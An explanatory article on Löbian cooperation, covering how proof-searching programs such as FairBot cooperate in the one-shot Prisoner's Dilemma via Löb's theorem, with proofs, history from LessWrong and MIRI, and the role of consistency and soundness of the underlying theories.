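# Löbian cooperation: programs that cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma by proving that the opponent will

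## The game with visible source code and the logic of provability

Löbian cooperation is a way for two computer programs to cooperate in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each program receives the other's source code and searches for a formal proof that the other will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. Löb's theorem, a result about what a mathematical theory can prove concerning its own proofs, implies that both searches succeed, even though each program's action depends on a proof about the other's action.

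Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, developed the idea for programs that search for proofs without limit, starting from a proof in an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, studied programs that stop searching at a fixed proof length. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, checked results of this kind in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof.

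### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays C** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Row plays D** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists label the four payoffs T = 3 (the temptation to defect on a cooperator), R = 2 (the reward for mutual cooperation), P = 0 (the punishment for mutual defection) and S = −1 (the sucker's payoff). Any numbers with T > R > P > S produce the same problem.

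If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the column player defects, the row player gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Defection is better in both cases, so it strictly dominates cooperation, and the same holds for the column player. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone. Both players get 0, although each would get 2 if both cooperated.

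Some authors have argued for cooperating anyway. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, traces one such argument to Anatol Rapoport in 1966. Two fully rational players in the same position will reason alike, as two good students given the same sum reach the same answer. Column will therefore decide whatever Row decides, so the choice is between 2 each and 0 each. Howard called this "clearly an unusual argument", since it seems to let Row's decision fix what Column does. He did not try to settle whether it is valid for people, and instead replaced them with computer programs, for which "the other player reasons as I do" has an exact meaning. He took the idea of letting each player inspect the other's program from the game theorist Ken Binmore, who thought cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma irrational.

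### Programs that read each other's code

In a source-code game, each player submits a program that takes the other program's source code as input and outputs C or D. The players then receive the payoffs in the table. Every program must give an answer. Tennenholtz, in *Program Equilibrium* (2004), ensured this with a programming language without loops, while Howard proposed a limit on running time.

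A pair of programs is a program equilibrium, in Tennenholtz's term, if neither player can get a higher payoff by submitting a different program while the other's stays the same. It is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players choose programs instead of C or D.

The two simplest programs ignore their input. CooperateBot always returns C, and DefectBot always returns D. A pair of DefectBots is a program equilibrium, because no program gets more than 0 against DefectBot. A pair of CooperateBots is not, because either player could switch to DefectBot and get 3.

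Visible code matters for a third program, which Barasz and colleagues named CliqueBot. It compares the opponent's source code with its own, character by character, and returns C if they are identical and D otherwise. Two identical CliqueBots therefore cooperate, and each player gets 2. If one player switches to any other program, the remaining CliqueBot defects, and the player who switched gets at most 0. The pair of CliqueBots is therefore a program equilibrium with mutual cooperation.

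The dominance argument is still valid, but it does not apply to a choice between programs, because it compares C with D while holding the opponent's action fixed. A player who changes programs also changes the source code that the opponent's program reads, which can change the opponent's action.

CliqueBot also never gets the payoff −1, because it cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, which receives the same input and so also cooperates. Barasz and colleagues call a program *unexploitable* if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. DefectBot is unexploitable because it never cooperates, but CooperateBot is exploitable.

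Howard, who called his version MIRROR, compared it with unconditional defection in an imaginary tournament with five copies of each program, in which every copy played every other copy once. Mutual cooperation earned each player 2 points and mutual defection earned 1. Each defector scored 9 points, while each MIRROR scored 13, earning 2 from each of the other four MIRRORs and 1 from each of the five defectors. As his paper was going to press, Howard learned that R. P. McAfee had reached the same result in an unpublished 1984 article. Tennenholtz rediscovered it in 2004 and established it in game theory.

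In the Prisoner's Dilemma a player can always secure at least 0 by defecting. Tennenholtz also proved that a pair of expected payoffs is the outcome of some program equilibrium if it gives each player at least 0 and the players can produce it by choosing C and D with some probabilities. Visible source code therefore makes mutual cooperation one of many stable outcomes.

CliqueBot has to compare the opponent's text with its own, but it cannot contain a literal copy of its whole text, because that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on without end. Howard's solution splits the program into a list of instructions and the same list stored as data, inside quotation marks. The instructions use the stored list twice, first to check that the opponent's text begins with that list, and then to check that the remainder is the list again in quotation marks. In Howard's BASIC version, lines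 10 to 180 do the checking and lines 190 to 360 repeat them as data. Programmers call this technique quining. Kleene's recursion theorem gives the general result that, for any computable procedure that takes a program's text as an input, there is a program that carries out the procedure on its own text.

### From comparing texts to proving behaviour

CliqueBot's test is too narrow. If a variable in one of two copies is renamed from `opponent` to `other`, the programs still follow the same rule, but each receives a text that differs from its own, so both defect and get 0. Howard pointed out that a few extra spaces have the same effect, and Barasz and colleagues that two CliqueBots written with different numerical encodings defect against each other. A population of such programs would split into groups that cooperate internally and defect against everyone else over meaningless differences.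 Howard remarked that such divisions also occur in the real world.

As one repair, Howard suggested a program that checks only whether the opponent uses the same subroutine for the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the rest of the two programs may differ. Another is to give the program a list of acceptable opponents. Barasz and colleagues object that a list only records decisions the programmer has already made and does not help with opponents the programmer did not foresee.

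A better test would depend on what the opponent does. The direct way to find out is to run the opponent's program on one's own code. This works against CooperateBot and DefectBot, but when two such simulators meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on forever, and neither reaches a decision.

A program can also establish facts about another program by proving them. For example, DefectBot's code is enough to prove what it returns, without running it. Critch and colleagues' programs go through strings of text in alphabetical order, up to some maximum length, and check whether each is a valid proof of a chosen statement about the opponent. Without a maximum, the search would run forever whenever no proof exists. Barasz and colleagues avoid this problem by idealising a program X as a formula of arithmetic. Applying the formula to an opponent Y gives a sentence, and X cooperates with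 Y if the sentence is true and defects if it is false. They can then define a program by whether a proof exists, regardless of how long it takes to find. Whether the programs cooperate becomes a question about what a formal theory proves.

### Proofs, and sentences about proofs

The theory is Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its language has symbols for zero, adding one, addition and multiplication, and the usual logical vocabulary ("and", "not", "for all"). Its axioms give the rules for these operations and the principle of mathematical induction. A formal proof of a sentence is a finite list of sentences ending with that sentence, in which every line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, such as the rule that leads from φ and φ → ψ to ψ. A computer can check a proof mechanically.

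PA has symbols for numbers but not for programs or proofs, so Kurt Gödel's solution was to code programs and proofs as numbers. A computer stores a text file as a string of digits, which can be read as one very large number. Such a coding gives every sentence and every proof a number. "The list with number x is a proof of the sentence with number y" is then a relation between two numbers that a computer can check and the language of PA can express. The same holds for the steps of a computation, so PA can also express "program X returns C when its input is the code of Y". Logicians abbreviate this as [X(Y) = C]. It doesn't matter which programming language X is written in.

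□φ denotes the arithmetical sentence "there is a number that codes a PA proof of φ". It is easy to confuse with PA ⊢ φ, the statement that PA proves φ. As Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI Safety*, PA ⊢ φ is an assertion that mathematicians make about PA from outside the theory, while □φ is a sentence in the language of PA, so it can occur as a line in a PA proof or as part of a longer sentence such as □φ → ψ.

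□φ is true exactly when PA ⊢ φ, but PA cannot decide every sentence of the form □φ. If φ has a proof in PA, PA can prove □φ by checking that proof. If φ has no proof, □φ is false, but checking candidate proofs one at a time will never show this, because there are infinitely many.

Most arguments about proof-based programs rely on three facts about the box, known as the derivability conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* credits this formulation to Martin Löb, who simplified earlier conditions of David Hilbert and Paul Bernays.

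1. If PA ⊢ φ, then PA ⊢ □φ. Whenever PA proves a sentence, PA also proves that the sentence is provable.
2. PA ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). PA proves that if an implication and its premise are both provable, so is its conclusion. One writes the two proofs one after the other and adds a line.
3. PA ⊢ □φ → □□φ. PA proves that if φ is provable, then it is provable that φ is provable. This is the first condition again, except that here the reasoning takes place inside PA.

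The diagonal lemma is the arithmetic counterpart of Kleene's theorem. For any property of numbers that PA can express, there is a sentence that PA proves equivalent to the claim that the sentence's own code number has that property. A program that is a formula of arithmetic can therefore refer to itself, as a BASIC program can.

The three conditions do not include □φ → φ, which means that if φ is provable, then φ is true. Every sentence of this form is true, because PA proves only true sentences. But by Löb's theorem, PA proves □φ → φ only when it proves φ.

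### Consistency, soundness and stronger theories

A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction. Write ⊥ for some fixed contradiction, such as 0 = 1. Then ¬□⊥, also written Con(PA), expresses that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory containing a certain amount of arithmetic can prove its own consistency (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*). So if PA is consistent, it does not prove ¬□⊥.

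Adding the missing sentence ¬□⊥ to PA as an axiom gives the theory PA+1. By Gödel's theorem, PA+1 does not prove its own consistency either, so one can add that as an axiom too and obtain PA+2. In general, PA+(n+1) is PA+n with the added axiom that PA+n is consistent. All the added axioms are true. The axioms of PA hold for the natural numbers, so PA proves only truths and therefore no contradiction. This makes the first added axiom true, and the same reasoning applies to PA+1 and each theory after it.

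A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. Every sound theory is consistent, since a contradiction is false, but a consistent theory can be unsound. The standard example is PA+¬Con(PA), which adds to PA the false axiom □⊥, meaning "there is a PA proof of a contradiction". The theory is still consistent, because if adding □⊥ led to a contradiction, PA would prove ¬□⊥, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. No computation can refute □⊥ either, because the axiom asserts that a number encoding such a proof exists, and a computer can only check candidates one at a time, without ever ruling out all of them.

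A program that cooperates if PA proves a contradiction and defects otherwise will always defect. But PA+¬Con(PA) proves that it cooperates, and a player whose program relied on that proof would receive −1. For this reason, Duclaux and colleagues assume throughout that the programs' proof system is sound, so a proof that the opponent cooperates guarantees that it does.

For every opponent X, PA proves [DefectBot(X) = D], since the proof only has to follow a program that returns D whatever its input. Barasz and colleagues note that PA does not prove ¬□[DefectBot(X) = C], the statement that there is no PA proof that DefectBot cooperates with X. PA+1 does prove it, and they call this distinction essential.

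The derivability conditions show why. PA proves that DefectBot does not cooperate, so it proves [DefectBot(X) = C] → ⊥. By the first condition PA proves that this implication is provable, and by the second it follows that PA proves

□[DefectBot(X) = C] → □⊥.

If PA proved that DefectBot cooperates, PA would be inconsistent. PA+1 has the axiom ¬□⊥, so it can conclude ¬□[DefectBot(X) = C]. PA cannot conclude this. Any sentence follows from a contradiction, so PA also proves the converse, □⊥ → □[DefectBot(X) = C]. A PA proof of ¬□[DefectBot(X) = C] would therefore give a PA proof of ¬□⊥, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

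The second half of this argument does not depend on DefectBot. For every sentence φ, PA proves □⊥ → □φ, so PA never proves that φ has no PA proof, however obviously false φ may be. A program that cooperates exactly when PA proves a particular φ will defect if φ has no PA proof, but proving that it defects requires an axiom beyond those of PA.

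## FairBot against itself: cooperation from Löb's theorem

FairBot cooperates with an opponent if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and defects otherwise. In pseudocode, with X standing for the opponent's source code:

```
FairBot(X):
    if PA proves [X(FairBot) = C]:
        return C
    otherwise:
        return D
```

FairBot's definition mentions FairBot, because the sentence it looks for is about what X does on reading FairBot's code. The diagonal lemma makes a definition of this kind possible. For every opponent X, PA proves the equivalence

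[FairBot(X) = C] ↔ □[X(FairBot) = C].

FairBot's action therefore depends on what PA proves about the opponent's behaviour and not, like CliqueBot's, on the wording of the opponent's code.

### Why the outcome is not obvious

Two programs that each run the other's code never reach a decision. FairBot does not run its opponent, but its definition contains a similar loop. Each FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the other cooperates, and the other's action depends on a proof about the first. Levine remarks that this seems to leave nowhere to start building a proof. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection also both look self-consistent. If the two FairBots cooperate, each found a correct proof that the other cooperates. If they defect, neither found a proof, and no correct proof could have existed because the other program defects.

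One could treat the two programs as a pair of equations and look for actions that satisfy both, which is roughly what *Program equilibrium—a program reasoning approach* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2013) does. Barasz and colleagues object that many interesting cases have several solutions or none. If each program copies the other, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both solutions. If one program copies its opponent and the other does the opposite of its opponent, there is no solution.

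Replacing "the opponent cooperates" with "PA proves that the opponent cooperates" changes this. Let A be the sentence that FairBot cooperates with an exact copy of itself. FairBot's definition then gives PA ⊢ A ↔ □A, so A is equivalent to the statement that PA proves A. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence of this kind is provable. Such a sentence is true if it has a proof and false if it has none, and neither case is obviously contradictory. In 1955 Martin Löb showed that every such sentence is provable.

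### Löb's theorem and its proof

Löb's theorem covers more than Henkin's sentences. For any sentence φ,

if PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.

The proof uses the diagonal lemma to construct a sentence ψ that PA proves equivalent to □ψ → φ, so ψ means "if this sentence is provable, then φ". The rest uses only ordinary logic and the three derivability conditions: if PA proves α, then PA proves □α; PA proves that □(α → β) and □α together imply □β; and PA proves that □α implies □□α.

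| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ) | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)) | left-to-right half of line 1, first condition |
| 3 | □ψ → □(□ψ → φ) | line 2, second condition |
| 4 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ) | line 3, second condition again |
| 5 | □ψ → □□ψ | third condition |
| 6 | □ψ → □φ | lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □φ → φ | the theorem's assumption |
| 8 | □ψ → φ | lines 6 and 7 |
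| 9 | ψ | line 8, right-to-left half of line 1 |
| 10 | □ψ | line 9, first condition |
| 11 | φ | lines 8 and 10 |

Lines 1 to 6 hold for every φ, true or false. They show that any proof of ψ can be turned into a proof of φ. A proof of ψ yields a proof of □ψ → φ, because the two statements are equivalent. Checking the proof of ψ also yields a proof of □ψ, and these two results together give a proof of φ. The assumption is used only at line 7, to get from "φ is provable" to φ. Line 8 is the right-hand side of the equivalence that defines ψ, so PA proves ψ, and φ follows.

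A shorter argument uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose PA proves □φ → φ, and add ¬φ to PA as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves ¬□φ, the statement that PA does not prove φ. PA can prove that this statement is equivalent to the consistency of PA together with ¬φ. The enlarged theory therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Since ¬φ contradicts PA, PA proves φ. Conversely, Levine notes that Gödel's theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which φ is a contradiction.

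### Two FairBots cooperate

Let A be the statement that FairBot cooperates with an exact copy of itself. If PA proves A, FairBot finds the proof and returns C. This follows from FairBot's code and is provable in PA, so PA ⊢ □A → A. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ A. Both programs therefore find a proof of A and cooperate.

This version uses the fact that the two programs are the same, so that one sentence describes both actions. Barasz and colleagues call this "a tidy logical accident" and give a second proof for two separate implementations, FairBot₁ and FairBot₂. Let A now be [FairBot₁(FairBot₂) = C], and let B be [FairBot₂(FairBot₁) = C]. FairBot₁ cooperates if it finds a proof of B, and FairBot₂ cooperates if it finds a proof of A. PA can read this off the two programs:

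1. PA ⊢ (□B → A) ∧ (□A → B), from the code.
2. PA ⊢ (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B), by combining the two implications.
3. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), because a proof of "A and B" contains everything needed to prove each part.
4. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from the previous two lines.
5. PA ⊢ A ∧ B, by Löb's theorem.

Barasz and colleagues call the situation in line 1 a *Löbian circle*. Each implication assumes a proof about the other program, so neither is enough to prove what either program does. Löb's theorem applies to the sentence that both cooperate.

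The proof of Löb's theorem, with A ∧ B substituted for φ, can be stated in words. Let ψ be the sentence "if this sentence is provable, then both FairBots cooperate". Suppose ψ has a proof. That proof can be extended to a proof that both FairBots cooperate, which both programs will find, so both will cooperate. This proves that if ψ is provable, both cooperate, which is ψ itself. So ψ is provable, and both cooperate.

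An exhaustive search through all strings of symbols eventually reaches every proof, including this one, so the programs do not need to contain Löb's theorem or any strategy for using it. The conclusion does not depend on PA being sound or even consistent, because FairBot cooperates if a proof exists and, by the argument above, one does.

### Why they do not both defect

The same argument does not work for mutual defection. To apply Löb's theorem, PA would have to prove that if there is a proof that both FairBots defect, then both defect. But FairBot only searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates, and defects if there is none. A proof that FairBot₂ defects rules out a proof that it cooperates only if PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove about itself.

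LaVictoire, who wrote the paper with Barasz and four others, gave this explanation when he announced it on the forum LessWrong in June 2013. Both programs search for the same outcome, so a proof that one cooperates leads to a proof that the other does. Proofs of defection do not lead to each other, because the formal system "can't know it won't find a contradiction". More exactly, since PA proves A, a proof of ¬A would be a contradiction, so the implication □¬A → ¬A is equivalent in PA to PA's own consistency.

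The two FairBots cooperate because their code makes cooperation the response to finding a proof and defection the default. A program that defects if it finds a proof that its opponent defects, and cooperates otherwise, would defect against its copy for the same reason. The payoffs play no part in the result, and the proof would be the same if the table gave both players −100 for cooperating.

### Slepnev's proof and the objections to it

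Vladimir Slepnev, who posts on LessWrong as cousin_it, set out the idea there in 2010 as two puzzles in *AI cooperation in practice*. In the first, a program searches all proofs up to some enormous length, returns 1 if it finds a proof that it returns 1, and otherwise returns 0. Asking what it returns is Henkin's question applied to a computer program. The harder puzzle has two programs, A and B, each of which cooperates if it finds a proof that A and B return the same value. Slepnev described this as a formal version of Eliezer Yudkowsky's strategy of cooperating exactly when one expects the other player's choice to match one's own. He believed the answers were 1 and mutual cooperation, but warned that he had been studying the subject for only four days.

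Slepnev's proofs, which he put on the forum's wiki as Cousin it, follow the proof of Löb's theorem in twelve steps, with a limit on the length of the proof at each step. His program looks for a proof that the two outputs are equal, while FairBot looks for a proof that the opponent cooperates. Without length limits, the two rules always lead to the same action. Suppose PA proves that the opponent cooperates. Then the outputs are equal exactly when Slepnev's program cooperates, so a proof that it cooperates would make it cooperate, and by Löb's theorem there is such a proof. Conversely, suppose PA proves that the outputs are equal. Then PA also proves that Slepnev's program finds this proof and cooperates, and hence that the opponent does too.

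The program searches for a proof by checking strings of symbols one at a time, and checking whether a given string is a valid proof is a finite task. Several readers of the 2010 post thought that the reasoning had to be circular. One commenter on *AI cooperation in practice* argued that without a length limit the program falls into an infinite regress, because to return 1 it must first determine whether it will return 1. That would be right if the program worked out its answer by running itself. In the proof, the sentence ψ refers to itself, but each line follows from the axioms or from earlier lines, and no line assumes that ψ is true or that either program cooperates. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes FairBot's rule as a "potential circular dependency" that Löb's theorem resolves. The theorem does this by supplying a proof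 that starts from the code alone.

Another worry was that the argument proves too much. The program on Slepnev's wiki page looked for a proof that it returns 1, then for a proof that it returns 2, then 3, and returned 0 if all three searches failed. A commenter asked whether a second self-referential sentence, with 2 in place of 1, could be used to prove by the same steps that the program returns 2. The diagonal lemma does supply such a sentence, as it would for "0 = 1", but the proof also needs the assumption at line 7. For 1, that assumption is that if there is a proof that the program returns 1, the program returns 1, which holds because the program looks for that proof first. The corresponding assumption is not available for 2, because the program looks for a proof that it returns 2 only after the search for 1 has failed. Another reader had assumed that "if it is provable, it is true"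 could be proved for every sentence, and withdrew the point on seeing that Löb's theorem rules this out.

The worry is reasonable, because Löb's argument has the same shape as Curry's paradox, with "provable" in place of "true". Curry's paradox uses a sentence meaning "if this sentence is true, then φ". Suppose the sentence is true. Then φ follows. So if the sentence is true, φ holds, which is what the sentence means, so it is true, and φ holds. This would prove any φ, because "if φ is true, then φ" is available for every φ. PA does not prove "if φ is provable, then φ" for every φ, so Löb's argument works only when that implication can be established some other way, as it can for two FairBots from their source code.

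Slepnev's 2010 post did not suggest running such programs. He guessed that the proof would have a length of around 10,000, and a commenter estimated that a computer the size of the universe could search exhaustively only up to a length of about 500.

In May 2012 he posted sections of a draft paper, *Loebian cooperation, version 2*, which defined a set of programs by two conditions. First, a program in the set never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. Second, the formal theory has a short proof that the program cooperates whenever it finds a proof that its output equals its opponent's. Any two programs in the set cooperate with each other and form a Nash equilibrium, even if their code differs. This result depends on a length-limited version of Löb's theorem, which the draft stated but did not yet prove.

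The following April, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley held the workshop where Barasz and colleagues developed their paper. The preprint came out in June 2013, and the version dated January 2014 reproduces Slepnev's proof with his permission.

### FairBot against programs that ignore it

DefectBot returns D on every input, and PA proves [DefectBot(FairBot) = D]. If PA is consistent, it does not also prove [DefectBot(FairBot) = C], so FairBot finds no proof and defects, and both players get 0. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every sentence, including the false [DefectBot(FairBot) = C], so FairBot would cooperate and get −1.

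For the same reason, PA cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. [FairBot(DefectBot) = C] is equivalent in PA to □[DefectBot(FairBot) = C], which is equivalent to □⊥. FairBot's defection is therefore equivalent in PA to the consistency of PA, which PA+1 can prove.

Readers of *AI cooperation in practice* argued over this point using an opponent they called Defection Rock. One commenter reasoned that Slepnev's program should be able to prove that it defects against the rock. It would then have a proof that both outputs are D and therefore equal, so its rule would make it cooperate. Slepnev replied that the proof that his program defects assumes that its proof checker is correct, which people can assume from outside but the program cannot prove. In arithmetic, the sentence "the program defects against the rock" is equivalent to "there is no proof that the program defects against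 the rock". This is the kind of sentence Gödel used for his first incompleteness theorem. If PA is consistent, the sentence is true but PA does not prove it.

No opponent can exploit FairBot if PA is sound, meaning that everything PA proves is true. If FairBot cooperates with X, then PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, so X does cooperate. Levine states the assumption more narrowly, requiring PA to be right only about the outputs of the programs in question.

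Consistency alone is enough to protect FairBot from exploitation when the opponent is an ordinary program that always halts. If such a program returns D to FairBot, PA can prove this by tracing the program's computation, and a consistent theory cannot also prove that the program returns C. Soundness is needed for idealised opponents whose action depends on whether a proof of any length exists. When such an opponent defects because there is no proof, no finite computation establishes that it defects. For example, a FairBot that searched for proofs in the consistent but unsound theory PA+¬Con(PA) would lose to a program that cooperates exactly when PA proves a contradiction.

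A pair of FairBots is therefore a program equilibrium. Each player gets 2, and a player could get more only by submitting a program that defects while FairBot cooperates. No such program exists, because FairBot is unexploitable.

FairBot does not exploit even an opponent that always cooperates. CooperateBot returns C whatever it reads, so PA proves [CooperateBot(FairBot) = C] in a few lines, and FairBot cooperates. It gets 2, but it could have safely defected and gotten 3, since CooperateBot's action does not depend on its opponent's. Barasz and colleagues regard this as FairBot's main flaw. The test FairBot uses does not distinguish an opponent that would defect against a defector from one that cooperates with everybody.

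## FairBots with different code and different formal theories

The Löbian circle shows that two separately written FairBots cooperate when both search for proofs in PA. Two programmers working independently could also choose different programming languages, ways of numbering sentences and proofs, or axioms. Their FairBots can still cooperate, although a false axiom can make a FairBot exploitable.

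### Different languages, wordings and codings

The proof of the Löbian circle uses only the fact that each FairBot cooperates if PA proves that the other does. Any two programs for which PA can establish this will cooperate, even if their code is different. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014), in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, contrast this with the two original CliqueBots. Howard wrote his in BASIC, while McAfee defined his as a formula in the mathematical theory of computable functions. These two programs would defect against each other, even if an interpreter made each readable to the other. A FairBot in BASIC, however, would cooperate with a FairBot defined by Kleene's recursion theorem. FairBot needs a correct description of the opponent's programming language to translate the opponent's code into a sentence of arithmetic.

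The same holds for other opponents. A version of CooperateBot might do a page of irrelevant arithmetic before returning C. PA proves that it returns C, so FairBot cooperates with it as it does with the original. Barasz and colleagues call two programs Y and Z *behaviourally equivalent* if, for every opponent, PA proves that Y cooperates with that opponent exactly when Z does. PA then proves

[Y(FairBot) = C] ↔ [Z(FairBot) = C],

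and by the derivability conditions it also proves that one side is provable exactly when the other is. FairBot therefore takes the same action against Y as against Z.

A FairBot's action can depend on the theory it searches for proofs in, even against an opponent that always cooperates. For example, a program that cooperates unless PA proves 0 = 1 always cooperates, because PA is consistent, but PA cannot prove that the program does. A FairBot that searches in PA therefore finds no proof and defects, getting 3, although it cooperates with CooperateBot, which takes the same actions. A FairBot that searches in PA+1 finds a proof immediately and cooperates, because PA+1 has the consistency of PA as an axiom.

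A forum post, *Is there only one FairBot?*, asks whether a program is equivalent to FairBot whenever it is unexploitable, cooperates with its copy and tests only how the opponent acts against it. One commenter answered that this is true if the program's condition has no nested boxes (provability operators), and false if nesting is allowed. The counterexample is a program that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that the opponent cooperates. It cooperates with its copy by Löb's theorem, and it is unexploitable if PA is sound.

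Both FairBot and the double-box version defect against DefectBot, but PA+1 can prove this only of FairBot. FairBot's defection is equivalent to the consistency of PA, which is an axiom of PA+1, while the double-box version's is equivalent to the consistency of PA+1, which PA+1 cannot prove. PrudentBot cooperates only if there is a proof that its opponent cooperates with it and a PA+1 proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot. It therefore cooperates with FairBot and defects against the double-box version.

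### Cooperation across two theories

Suppose that FairBot₁ searches for proofs in a theory T₁ and FairBot₂ in a theory T₂. In a remark after their theorem on FairBot, Barasz and colleagues note that the two cooperate if some theory S meets three conditions: Löb's theorem holds for S, T₁ and T₂ both prove everything that S proves, and S proves that they do.

They state the condition without a separate proof, but it can be proved by the Löbian circle, using a separate box for each theory. Let □ₛφ, □₁φ and □₂φ mean that S, T₁ and T₂, respectively, prove φ. Let A be the sentence that FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂, and B the sentence that FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁.

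| Line | S proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (□₁B → A) ∧ (□₂A → B) | the code of the two programs |
| 2 | □ₛ(A ∧ B) → (□ₛA ∧ □ₛB) | a proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each part |
| 3 | (□ₛB → □₁B) ∧ (□ₛA → □₂A) | S can verify that T₁ and T₂ prove whatever S proves |
| 4 | □ₛ(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B) | lines 1, 2 and 3 |
| 5 | A ∧ B | Löb's theorem for S |

Since S proves both A and B, T₁ proves B and T₂ proves A. FairBot₁ therefore finds a proof of B in T₁, FairBot₂ finds a proof of A in T₂, and both return C. When the two theories are the same, S can be that theory, and line 3 is trivial.

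The proof does not assume that any of the three theories is sound. T₁ and T₂ can also contradict each other, because the proof needs them to agree only on the theorems of S. Barasz and colleagues give the example of FairBots over PA+¬Con(PA) and PA+1. The first theory has □⊥ as an axiom and the second has ¬□⊥, so no consistent theory contains both.

Here S can be PA. Each theory adds one axiom to PA, so every PA proof is also a proof in both theories. PA can verify this from the two lists of axioms, and Löb's theorem holds for PA. By the table, PA proves that both programs cooperate, and both do cooperate.

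The FairBot over PA+¬Con(PA) could also find its proof in another way. If PA is inconsistent, so is PA+1, and a FairBot over an inconsistent theory cooperates with everyone because it finds a proof of every sentence. PA+¬Con(PA) can therefore use its false axiom to prove that the FairBot over PA+1 cooperates. The conclusion is true in this match, but only because the Löbian argument also establishes it.

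### How an opponent exploits an unsound theory

That kind of reasoning leads to a wrong answer against other opponents. Let Z be the program that cooperates with any opponent if and only if PA proves 0 = 1, and let FairBot₁ search for proofs in PA+¬Con(PA).

1. From Z's definition, PA proves [Z(FairBot₁) = C] ↔ □⊥, so PA+¬Con(PA) proves it too.
2. PA+¬Con(PA) has □⊥ as an axiom, so it proves [Z(FairBot₁) = C].
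3. FairBot₁ finds this proof and cooperates.
4. PA does not prove 0 = 1, so Z defects.

FairBot₁ gets −1 and Z gets 3. Two FairBots over PA+¬Con(PA) cooperate with each other, but they are not a program equilibrium, because either player could switch to Z and get 3 instead of 2.

An opponent could exploit FairBot₁ even if the opponent's programmer didn't intend it to. For example, a CliqueBot might cooperate if PA proves that its opponent's text is identical to its own, and defect otherwise. FairBot₁'s text is different, so no proof exists and the CliqueBot defects. But PA+¬Con(PA) proves that the CliqueBot cooperates, because an inconsistent PA would prove that any two texts are identical, so FairBot₁ cooperates. For the same reason, FairBot₁ cooperates with every program that cooperates if PA proves some fixed sentence and defects otherwise, even when the sentence has no proof and the program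 defects.

### How much soundness is enough

If every program halts, FairBot can't be exploited as long as its theory is consistent and contains PA, because such a theory proves what each program actually does. For example, suppose Z searches only the first million strings for a PA proof of 0 = 1. PA+¬Con(PA) proves that this version of Z defects, since those strings can be checked one by one. Because PA+¬Con(PA) is consistent, it doesn't also prove that Z cooperates, so FairBot₁ defects too. Z can exploit FairBot₁ only if its search has no limit.

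Consistency is not enough when programs may run forever. Suppose a program that never answers counts as defecting. Z can then be an ordinary program that searches for a PA proof of 0 = 1 and returns C if it finds one, so Z cooperates exactly when its search stops. Logicians call claims that a computation eventually stops Σ₁ sentences, and a theory is Σ₁-sound if every Σ₁ sentence it proves is true.

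Under this rule, a FairBot over a theory T that contains PA is unexploitable exactly when T is Σ₁-sound. If T is Σ₁-sound, the opponent stops and returns C whenever T proves that it does. If T is not Σ₁-sound, T proves that some computation stops although it runs forever. A player can submit a program that runs this computation and returns C when it stops. T proves that this program cooperates, so FairBot cooperates, but the program runs forever, which counts as defecting. PA+¬Con(PA) is consistent but not Σ₁-sound, because it proves the false Σ₁ sentence □⊥.

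The idealised programs of Barasz and colleagues can also cooperate because a proof does *not* exist, as in "cooperate unless PA proves 0 = 1". Claims about these programs combine Σ₁ sentences using "and", "or" and "not". A commenter on the forum post *Yet More Modal Combat* suggested that Δ₂-soundness is enough for them, meaning that the theory proves no false Δ₂ sentence. Δ₂ is a somewhat larger class of sentences that contains all such combinations. Δ₂-soundness is still weaker than full soundness, which Duclaux and colleagues assume in their Lean proof that a FairBot with a limit on proof length is unexploitable.

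### What the theories must prove about each other

The proof of cooperation across theories depends on whether S can verify line 3 of the table, which is easy when each program's code contains the axioms of PA and a list of additional ones. Neither theory has to prove that the other is consistent or sound. For example, PA+¬Con(PA) proves that PA+1 is inconsistent, but the FairBots that use these two theories still cooperate.

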